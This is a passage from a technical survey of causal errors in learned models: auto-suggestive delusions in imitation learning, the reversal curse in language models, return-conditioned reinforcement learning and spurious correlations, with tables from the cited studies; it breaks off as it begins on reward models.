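The delusion is therefore worst when the expert's behaviour depends strongly on the hidden information and the world gives little feedback about that information. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that learned from them but does not get the forecast could infer from its own high speed that the road isn't icy.

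### The same mistake in text

For a language model, the hidden variable is whatever the people who wrote its training text knew, intended or felt. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name a research paper's author without enough information to identify them, and happens to output "Maxwell". That claim becomes part of the model's input. People who write such a sentence have usually looked it up, so the model's later text treats Maxwell as the likely author. If, say, people are right 95% of the time when they name an author and the model is right 5% of the time when it names one this way, the training conditional gives a 95% probability that Maxwell is the author, when the correct probability is 5%.

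Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information. For example, a model with the paper's title page in its input does not need to infer anything from its own guess. They also warn against adding a model's output to a later training set as if people had written it, because the next model would then learn to confirm the first one's guesses.

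### Training with an expert at hand

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme in which the model acts while an expert who knows the hidden variable watches. Each round has three steps:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert reveals what he would have done. The log loss on the expert's action trains the model's prediction, but the game continues from the model's action.
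3. The model predicts the next observation, and the log loss on the actual observation trains that prediction.

They call the step 2 signal counterfactual, because it concerns an action the expert did not take, and the step 3 signal factual.

The loss is the usual one, so training still selects the training conditional. The scheme works because it changes the data. The probability of a history together with θ is now

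P(θ) Πᵢ P(aᵢ|earlier history) P(oᵢ|θ, aᵢ, earlier history).

The model chose its actions without knowing θ, so the factors for those actions are the same for every θ. They cancel in the probability of θ given the history, which leaves the correct update. In the box game, half of the boxes the model opens contain a frog, so it learns to predict a prize with 50% probability.

The scheme resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. DAgger was designed to prepare the learner for situations missing from the expert's records, a problem that can arise even when nothing is hidden. Ortega and colleagues argue that if the expert's actions depend on something hidden, the corrections are necessary no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

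### Learning from recordings alone

Often there is no expert to ask, only recordings. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model chooses box 2. The recording does not show what box 2 contained. Nor can the model use a recording in which the expert opened box 2, because in that game the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and observations would have this problem, unless one adds assumptions about the hidden variable.

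Vuorio and colleagues prove that such assumptions can be enough. Their proof requires infinitely many recordings of infinite length, a hidden variable that stays fixed within each recording, and an expert who repeatedly tries every action in every situation. Each recording then shows how its world responds to every action, so the learner can work out which recorded worlds match the one it is in without using its own choices as evidence. The theorem does not cover the box game, because the expert there never opens the wrong box.

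Their practical method needs less from the recordings but requires access to the environment. The learner explores the environment, and a second model learns from the results to infer the hidden variable and then labels the expert's recordings. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), methods that learn the interventional policy when the hidden context stays fixed generally need an interactive expert or simulator.

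Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner that trains on its own behaviour can eventually match the expert's average performance, provided that the history reveals the hidden context in time and that early mistakes are not permanent. Their guarantee is much weaker for behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's actions from recordings, because it adds up all the early errors. They also tested both approaches on a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner could only tell whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The cloned model performed worse when it was given the last five time steps as input, although they should have helped it infer the target speed. DAgger, which trains on the learner's own behaviour, did not suffer a similar decline.

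### When a model mistakes an effect for a cause

Extra input can harm a model trained by imitation, even when its input already includes everything relevant. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the model has braked. A model trained with the dashboard masked has to learn from the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

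The brake light is a spurious feature, and the expert's previous action creates its correlation with the current one. Held-out recordings do not reveal the problem, since the expert is still the one driving in them. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game world of Grand Theft Auto V:

| Input | Perplexity on recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
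|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Image only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model with the history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The history contains useful information, but it also reveals the previous action. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, for example, the model with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out recordings but also a lower score in play.

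De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then finding the subset that contains only the causes of the expert's actions. The search uses either an expert's answers in selected situations or the total reward the network earns with each subset. Searching by reward worked better, and on two control tasks it took only tens of episodes to approach the performance of a model without the misleading input. Asking an expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant features, which raw images don't do, and it was tested only in settings simpler than real driving.

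Other researchers have tried to do without an expert or a reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses models that copy the previous action, and presents a method that trains on recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify misleading inputs by varying the starting state of an episode, but demonstrate this only on two simple control systems. Swamy and colleagues doubt that methods without interaction can offer strong guarantees when part of the context is hidden.

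### Guessing who is playing

A model can also go wrong when it has full information about the world, because it lacks information about who produced the records. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning, regardless of the later choices, and every other sequence loses.

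Suppose the records come from people who play at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A model that predicts the moves of winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This correctly predicts what winners in the records did, but it is a poor way to play, because the model would always win after starting with a diamond. Every recorded winner who started with a diamond then chose two more diamonds, so the model would too.

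The confounder here is the player's identity. In the records, players who play a diamond first usually spoil the plan later. The model's choice of first move reflects those players' later mistakes, although the model would not make them. As a result, it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this step by step:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
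|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model of the winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general for games of limited length with finitely many states and moves, which end in a win or a loss. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a player chooses action a in state s, and G(π) for the same player's choices among winning games only. Their measure of incoherence is

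κ(π) = Σ_s KL(G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original players choose every action with some probability in every state, then applying G again and again leads to an optimal player, and κ goes to zero. With a single decision, k rounds of retraining give

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) P(win|a)ᵏ,

so the actions with the best chance of winning gradually displace the rest. The proof extends this to longer games by working backwards from the last move. The theorem assumes perfect learning and an unlimited number of rounds.

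### Training on the model's own actions

Retraining also removes auto-suggestive delusions, and Douglas and colleagues show that this requires no expert. If the model plays the box game itself and trains on the results, half of its records end with a frog, and it learns the correct probability of 50%. The model must act in new games and observe the real outcomes, but it doesn't need to observe the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues warn against adding the model's output to a text collection without those outcomes.

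To test this, Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned that the lock opens after an expert's last flip, so it predicted success after its own flips too. Retraining it on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, lowered the divergence between its predictions and the correct probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still could not know the five random settings.

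They tested incoherence with tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games and then predicted the moves of winners:

| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
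| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, but incoherence fell in the first round and rose again in the second. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. But the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence. The evidence on delusions is more direct, because the padlock experiment measured the faulty prediction itself.

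### Language-model agents today

Developers now train many language-model agents by reinforcement learning, often on tasks such as programming where the environment shows whether an action worked. The model generates its own earlier actions during this training, as the theory requires, so both faults should shrink on tasks that resemble the training tasks. An agent that guesses the cause of a bug and then sees its fix fail gets evidence against its guess, as it would from finding the frog in the box.

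This may not remove the faults everywhere. Reinforcement learning usually rewards actions rather than accurate predictions of what follows them, so it may lack the factual signal used in Ortega and colleagues' scheme. An agent could learn to test its guesses because testing leads to reward, while still overestimating guesses it can't test. The habits learned from human text may well persist where nobody checks the answer during training, as with an obscure question about authorship. Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models, and left the effect of training on human feedback to future work.

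There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a language model that reasons in writing before it acts, in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. The model saw the whole grid but none of its previous moves, so the experiment could not show whether it treats those moves as evidence. A more relevant test replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, and its forced choice of action followed the replaced text. This could happen because the model mistakes its own text for evidence, or because it writes down a decision and then carries it out. Three other failures were of a different kind, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

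Recent work shows that the older problems still matter in imitation learning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can imitate its demonstrations with low error and still fail when it acts on its own. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that cloned policies can rely on inputs that stand in for a hidden context, and may fail when that context changes. Neither finding establishes what happens in language models after reinforcement learning.

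In a direct test, an experimenter could insert a random guess into an agent's earlier output, such as a claim about which of two files contains a bug, and ask the agent for the probability that the guess is right. Because the guess is random, that probability should be the same as if the guess were not there. If it is higher, the agent is treating its own words as evidence.

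## Using a model for the reverse conditional

Someone who has a model of P(B|A) may need P(A|B). For example, a language model may learn from its training text to continue a director's name with the title of her film, but a user may give it the title and ask for the director. A related problem arises when a model has learned which actions preceded which results, but its users want to know which action will lead to a good result.

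### What the inversion needs

Bayes' rule turns one conditional into the other:

P(a|b) = P(b|a) P(a) / Σ_a′ P(b|a′) P(a′).

Computing P(a|b) from P(b|a) also requires the prior P(a) and a sum over every possible value of a. In the disease test, a has only two values, so a hospital that knows the disease's prevalence among its patients can do the calculation by hand.

When a network trained to output P(B|A) receives B, it processes B like any other input, without carrying out this calculation. If B never came first in training, the loss did not constrain the resulting output. The network may still get the answer right, but only if it happens to generalise from one direction to the other.

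### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models generalise in this way. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about them. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions with these accuracies:

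| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because an exact match is harder for a description than for a name. In the reverse direction, Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the probabilities the models gave to the right name and to a random name in any of twelve training runs, which covered four model sizes. Using larger models, a bigger dataset or another model family (Llama) did not help.

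Models easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt. They have difficulty only when they must recall the fact from training, so the failure is not one of logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" changes the network so that it predicts B better after A, and that this change does not depend on whether the network will later have to predict A from B.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs. They acknowledge that this experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the facts appeared in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama models without such training had the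 same gap. The two questions also differ in difficulty, because a film star's name usually identifies one person, while several people may share the name of the star's mother.

The main experiment has limits too, since it only fine-tuned models on a small set of synthetic facts. However, Berglund and colleagues cite a study that found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Another study measured the influence of individual training examples and found that examples in the matching order affected a model's answers far more than examples in the reverse order.

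The shorthand "A is B" can also mislead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the inverse relation, not just the same words with A and B exchanged. For example, "Alice is Bob's mother" implies that Bob is Alice's child, not that Bob is Alice's mother. The curse also has little to do with cause and effect. It concerns the order of words in the training text, which need not be the causal order. A question may come before its answer in the text, for instance, even if the answer existed first.

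### The order of factorisation

The joint probability of a two-token text can be factorised as either P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁) or P(x₂)P(x₁|x₂). *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) attributes the reversal curse to next-token training fitting only the first, left-to-right factorisation. For an ideal joint distribution, fitting one factorisation would determine the other. In a network, though, the factors are outputs for different inputs, so good values for P(x₁) and P(x₂|x₁) don't guarantee a good value for P(x₁|x₂).

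On this account the remedy is to train on other factorisations as well. Kitouni and colleagues tested several training methods on a toy task with pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long:

| Training method | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with an extra copy of each text reversed token by token | 100% | 0% |
| Filling in blanks, always the same share of the text | 21% | 22% |
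| Filling in blanks, a random share of the text | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the text token by token fails because it also reverses the tokens within each key, so the model never learns to produce the key in its proper order. Masking a fixed share of the tokens fails partly because a key may be longer than the masked portion, in which case the model always sees part of the key. When the share is random, the model sometimes has to produce the whole key from the value alone.

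Reversing the order of the keys and values while leaving each intact also solves the task. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for ordinary text, keeping units such as names intact. But when Kitouni and colleagues used relations that hold in only one direction, a model trained on such reversed text drew the wrong inference 44% of the time. Marking the reversed passages with a delimiter reduced this to zero.

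The remedy is harder than it looks on the toy task. A model trained to fill in random shares of the text in biographies of 10,000 fictional people could name the person with a given birth date in 68% of cases, compared with 0% for next-token training. Its score on this task was still rising long after its score on giving a named person's birth date had reached 100%.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Models trained to predict the next token still have the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small model from 2025, and found accuracy near 0% on reversed questions. They then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to predict the name after reading the description. This raised accuracy on reversed questions to 45.0% for fictional celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons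 between nonsense words.

The most informative test kept the blanks but never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where the test was possible. So the improvement comes from training the model to predict A from B, and training it more generally to read in both directions is not enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal states for a fact and for its reverse, and found them far apart. In the Gemma model, a linear classifier could not distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. This suggests that the network stores the two directions separately instead of deriving one from the other, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

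Papers disagree somewhat about whether next-token training makes the reversal curse inevitable. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a way to overcome it in models that predict text from left to right. An earlier comparison, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), points to the training objective as the cause. GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

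There seems to be no published test of this kind on the largest models of 2026. Their users may rarely notice the problem, because well-known facts occur in both orders in a large collection of text, and models can reverse a fact when a search tool puts the relevant page in the prompt. But Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because many facts are mentioned only a few times.

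A model that reasons in writing can also answer a reverse question by recalling facts in the forward direction. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list film stars and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. This amounts to Bayes' rule with a short list of candidates in place of the full sum, and it fails if the list omits the right name.

### Earlier text given later text

The full sum is out of reach for text. Suppose the first ten tokens of a document are missing and the rest is known. The probability of a particular beginning is

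P(beginning|rest) = P(beginning, rest) / Σ P(other beginning, rest),

where the sum runs over every possible beginning. A left-to-right model can compute the numerator in one pass. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, the denominator has about 10⁴⁷ terms. Comparing two given beginnings is cheap, because the denominator is the same for both and cancels. Finding the probability of one of them, or drawing a beginning at random with the right probabilities, is not.

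*Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sum by training a model on such questions directly. Its method, AC-GPT, copies the known tokens to the front of the text and labels each copy with the token's original position. The model then predicts the missing tokens from left to right as usual, and every prediction can use the copies. Only the missing tokens count in the loss.

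The copies are necessary because the original tokens would leak answers. Suppose a text has four tokens and the third is known. The network's internal state at the third token has to include information about the first two, because it is used to predict the fourth. If the state at the first token, which is used to predict the second, could draw on the state at the third, it would receive information about the token it is used to predict. A separate copy of the third token does not contain that information.

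Because the architecture stays the same, existing models can learn the method by fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B. The figures are perplexities, where lower is better and a perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely tokens:

| Text to predict | Ordinary fine-tuning | AC-GPT |
|---|---|---|
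| Gaps between scattered known passages | 6.64 | 5.62 |
| The middle, given the beginning and the end | 6.36 | 6.26 |
| Everything, with nothing known | 6.64 | 6.81 |

AC-GPT scored 6.71 without the later text, so the gain in the first row comes from that text. The gain was similar in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The small gain in the second row is more disappointing, because filling in a missing middle is the most obvious use. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on more examples with a missing middle would increase it. The method also gets less training signal from each text than some alternatives do, because the known tokens don't count in the loss.

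They did not test it on reversed facts. It seems promising there because it makes earlier words prediction targets given later ones, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. But the model would learn the second conditional from examples, not by inverting the first, and a fact would still have to appear in training with the right words missing.

### Asking for a high return

Some models that choose actions learn the reverse conditional in training. In offline reinforcement learning, a model learns to act from recordings of earlier behaviour. One popular approach labels each recording with its return, the total reward it earned, and trains the model to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return. In use, someone enters a high return and the model takes the action it predicts. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. *RvS* (2021) describes a common framework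 for such methods, in which someone can enter a goal to reach instead of a return.

The return is an effect of the action, so this is an anticausal task. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write out what the model learns with unlimited data. If β(a|s) is the share of action a among the recordings in situation s, the policy for a requested return R is

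π(a|s, R) = β(a|s) P(R|s, a) / P(R|s).

An action is therefore more likely if it was common in the recordings or often led to exactly R. The formula doesn't include the action's average return.

Suppose that 1,000 recordings contain a safe action and a gamble in equal numbers. The safe action always pays 5. The gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise, so its average return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Of the 500 gambles, 50 paid 10, and no safe action did. The model has correctly learned that a return of 10 always followed a gamble:

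| Request | Share of gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| A return of 10 | 100% | −8 |
| A return of 5 | 0% | 5 |
| A return of −10 | 100% | −8 |
| None (imitate the recordings) | 50% | −1.5 |

Asking the model for a return of 10 produces the same behaviour as asking for −10, and a worse result than imitating the recordings. The user needs to know what return to expect from each action, P(R|do(a)), but the model has learned which action probably preceded a given return, and a good return is partly evidence of luck. More recordings would not change this. Retraining on the model's own successes gradually corrected the players in the game of diamonds and hearts, but it would not help here because the safe action never returns 10, so the model would keep gambling.

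Asking for a more modest return does not always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions that are equally common in the data. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of large losses the other half. A model asked for a return of 1 chooses this second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, although always choosing the first would guarantee the requested return.

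### When such a request is sound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- The requested return occurs in the recordings with a probability of at least α, whatever the starting situation.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that the reward or the next situation departs from its usual value with a probability of at most ε.
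- The request is updated consistently, which means subtracting each reward from it as soon as the model receives it.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task has H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

In the gamble example, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the bound is 2.2. Returns range from 0 to 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, and the actual shortfall is 0.9. If the environment is deterministic (ε = 0) and the user requests the best achievable return, the policy is optimal, even if the starting situation is random.

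Even when returns are nearly deterministic, conditioning on a high return can fail if good actions are rare in the data. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with a probability of 90% and makes up 10% of the recordings, while a bad one gives a return of 1 with a probability of 10% and makes up the other 90%. Each action then appears with a return of 1 in 9% of all recordings, so a model asked for a return of 1 picks each half the time. Its average return is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the only other return one could request is 0.

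Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, the approach may need far too much data. In one such example, learning the better first action in a task of H steps takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, which is ten billion for 20 steps. The approach also can't generally combine parts of different recordings. If some recordings go from home to the station and others from the station to the airport, none contains the return for the whole trip. Methods based on dynamic programming can join the two because they calculate the value of each situation from the values of those that follow it.

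In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, dynamic programming did better than return-conditioned models on most of the benchmark datasets, especially on mazes where the model had to join pieces of aimless paths. Return-conditioned models did well on a dataset of 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of handling a pen. Their simplicity and stability are an advantage with data like that.

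### Taking luck out of the request

Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained on unlimited data can reliably deliver a requested outcome if and only if the outcome carries no information about luck. This means that once the earlier situations and actions are known, learning the outcome does not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. A return of 10 fails this test because a gamble that wins 10% of the time always wins among recordings with that return.

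The ESPER method replaces returns with averages that satisfy the condition. One network sorts the recordings into clusters. A second network learns to predict the environment's next state using the cluster label, while the first is trained to make the label useless for that prediction but still informative about the actions. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with the average for its cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these averages. In the gamble example, the clusters would be the two actions, with average returns of 5 and −8. Requesting the higher average, 5, then selects the safe action.

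Paster and colleagues compared the best performance of each method on three games of chance, where the maximum is 1. CQL is a method that learns the values of actions:

| Game | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, as described above | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A simplified version of the puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

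The return-conditioned result for Connect Four is uncertain because the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.2 instead of 0.80. On 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with five million steps of data than with 5% of that data, as one would expect if the problem is conditioning on return rather than the amount of data. ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its two competing networks can be hard to train.

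Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards and still conditions on an average return. Two different behaviours may have the same average return. For example, a driver may do equally well by passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a model that blends the two may hit it.

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned summary z of what happens later in the recording. The summary may contain information about future actions, but a constraint prevents it from adding any information about the next reward or situation beyond what the history and current action already provide. A separate network estimates the average return V(z) for each summary. In use, the program draws many summaries and acts on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, if training is perfect and the constraint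 holds, V(z) equals the average return the policy will actually earn.

On the problem with a rare good action, their method came close to the best possible result at every setting, while the return-conditioned model chose at random. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player often slips sideways, the methods did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. At 70%, Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, while the new method still learned reasonable behaviour. The new method also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise. Like the models it improves on, it can't join up parts of different recordings.

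The proof also assumes that rewards and situations follow each action in the recordings with the same probabilities as in the real environment. A hidden confounder breaks this assumption. In the game with the prize and the frog, for example, each box averages one prize per game in the expert's recordings, and removing luck from the request does not correct this average.

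## Safety problems that come from the data and from the loss

Training on average returns stops a model from gambling for a return of 10, and this can be done with the same recordings. Correcting a model that picks a box at random and expects a prize requires records of new games. Many disagreements about the safety of learned systems are about whether a problem requires changing how the model trains on existing data or collecting new data.

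### Two tests

The literature has no standard terms for this distinction, so the labels here are ad hoc. A problem is data-based if applying the same loss to data from the required distribution would remove it, and loss-based if applying another objective to the same data would remove it. The closest match in the literature is probably a remark in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), which divides remedies for spurious correlations into methods that reshape the training objective and methods that modify the training examples.

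The required distribution is the one in which the model will work, with outcomes as they really occur. It can't mean a list of perfect actions to imitate, or every problem would be data-based. Some of the earlier examples come out as follows:

| Problem | Same loss, data from the required distribution | Same data, another objective |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital gets a faulty batch of tests | works | fails |
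| Severe cases get the drug more often, and nobody recorded severity | works (randomised trial) | fails |
| A model asked for a return of 10 gambles | fails | works (average returns) |
| The disease is rarer at the new hospital | works | works (reweighting) |
| Severe cases get the drug more often, and the records include severity | works (randomised trial) | works (adjustment) |
| A test is positive equally often in the sick and the healthy | fails | fails |

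A different objective often works only because someone adds information. Reweighting requires the new prevalence, adjustment requires a record of severity, and invariant risk minimisation requires a label for the environment each example came from.

Both tests assume unlimited data, which separates these problems from a shortage of data. More records from the same source would solve a shortage, such as when a clinic estimates the prevalence from only 20 patients. They would not help a hospital that uses a model from a place where the disease is ten times as common, because a million more records from that place would leave the model's output at 50%.

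Some safety problems are unrelated to learning and come from neither the data nor the loss. A swindler may use an accurate model of people to find easy victims, and making the model more accurate won't stop him.

### Can scale cure causal confusion?

A model is causally confused if it treats a correlation as a causal link, as the driving model did with the brake light. One argument from the safety debates of 2022 concludes that large models will remain confused however much they grow. It has four premises:

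1. Developers train large models mainly by lowering the average loss on a fixed collection of data.
2. Some correlations in the collection come from variables that nobody recorded, and a model can lower its loss by using them.
3. The strength of these correlations depends on the mix of sources, so more data with the same mix leaves them unchanged.
4. After training, the model works in places with a different mix, or its own actions change the mix.

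Suppose a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts, and the data don't include the weather. On sunny days 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream, and on other days 25% do. In training data from a city where 80% of the people in shorts were observed on sunny days, the conditional probability of buying ice cream given shorts is 77%. In data from a city where 40% were, it is 51%. A model that learns from equal numbers of people in shorts from both cities outputs 64%, which is too low for the first city and too high for the second.

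Adding records from the target city is therefore not enough. They would have to replace the other records, or every record would need a city label. Even a correct label doesn't help a shop that gives away shorts to sell more ice cream, because shorts don't make the weather sunny.

The arithmetic is right for a table with two columns, but large models learn from much richer data, including reports of randomised trials and explanations of why things happen. The probability of a result after the words "we assigned the participants at random" is an ordinary conditional probability in the text, but it is close to the interventional probability if researchers report their trials honestly. A model trained only to predict text can therefore learn some answers to causal questions.

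A large model can also infer the missing variable. A diary entry that mentions shorts may also mention sunscreen, a date or a town. A hundred earlier entries from the same town show how often the sun shines there, which is almost as useful as a city label. Defenders of the argument reply that without labels or interventions, a model can't identify which hidden variable is the right one. This is a real difficulty when the data are two columns of numbers, but it seems smaller when the data include thousands of people writing that hot weather makes them want ice cream.

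A model trained on a fixed dataset may still be able to run experiments later. From records of people who varied one thing at a time and watched the result, it can learn to do the same with a system the records don't cover. But it then has to treat its own manipulations as interventions, and models trained on recordings can fail to do this.

The first premise has become the least accurate, since developers now also use reinforcement learning. But this doesn't eliminate spurious correlations. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning learn to associate irrelevant cues with using a tool. The paper proposes changing the objective so that the reward depends on whether the tool was necessary.

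The argument therefore doesn't hold for every large model and every question. It is still convincing when nobody has written down the causes and the model can't run experiments, as with a company's private records or the side effects of a new drug.

### What an agent that adapts must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision, with a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. They prove that if the agent chooses well under a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer could reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's choices.

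The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable without consulting any other, for example by fixing its value or adding 5 to it. The theorem requires good choices under all of these and under every random mixture of them. It also assumes that:

- the decision doesn't influence the environment, which is true of diagnosis but not of driving;
- the best decision depends on the distribution of the environment, so that the agent has something to adapt to;
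- the observer knows the utility function.

In the disease test example, a doctor's choices can reveal her causal model. Suppose she treats a patient whenever the chance of disease is at least 30%, and she knows that a clerk has stamped every card "positive". The chance is then 10% if the disease causes the test result and 50% if the test result causes the disease, so she treats the patient only if her model says that the test result causes the disease.

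An observer can also recover the 10% from the doctor's decisions. If experimenters infect a share q of the patients before the clerk stamps the cards, the chance of disease becomes q + (1 − q) × 10%, which reaches 30% at q ≈ 22%. If the doctor begins to treat at that point, the observer can put 22% and 30% into the equation and solve for the original 10%. The proof also relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

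For an agent that always chooses optimally, the reconstruction is exact for every variable that influences the utility, except in finely tuned environments. One exception is a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome, not its average. If the agent falls short of the best utility by at most δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well.

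The theorem implies that a model trained only on pairs of test results and diagnoses can't be robust to every such change unless something else reveals the causal direction, because the data are consistent with either direction. It doesn't establish whether any actual model adapts that well, so it doesn't settle the argument about scale. Someone who thinks that large models do adapt well can use it to conclude that they have learned a good deal about causes.

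"Learned" is also weaker here than it sounds, because the theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that the observer gets the agent's policy for each change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such results rely on this setup to recover the world model, and instead studies agents that see only their own history. It also cites Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2025 extension to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, lists two other conditions under which agents must have learned a world model: rational preferences over interventions, and good performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals.

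The theorem does not cover some of the shifts that matter most in practice. Selection bias, for example, is not naturally described as an intervention, so an agent could satisfy all the theorem's conditions and still make mistakes at a clinic where healthy patients never return.

### Ratings as effects of responses

Developers of chatbots collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then trains to earn high rewards. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

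P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

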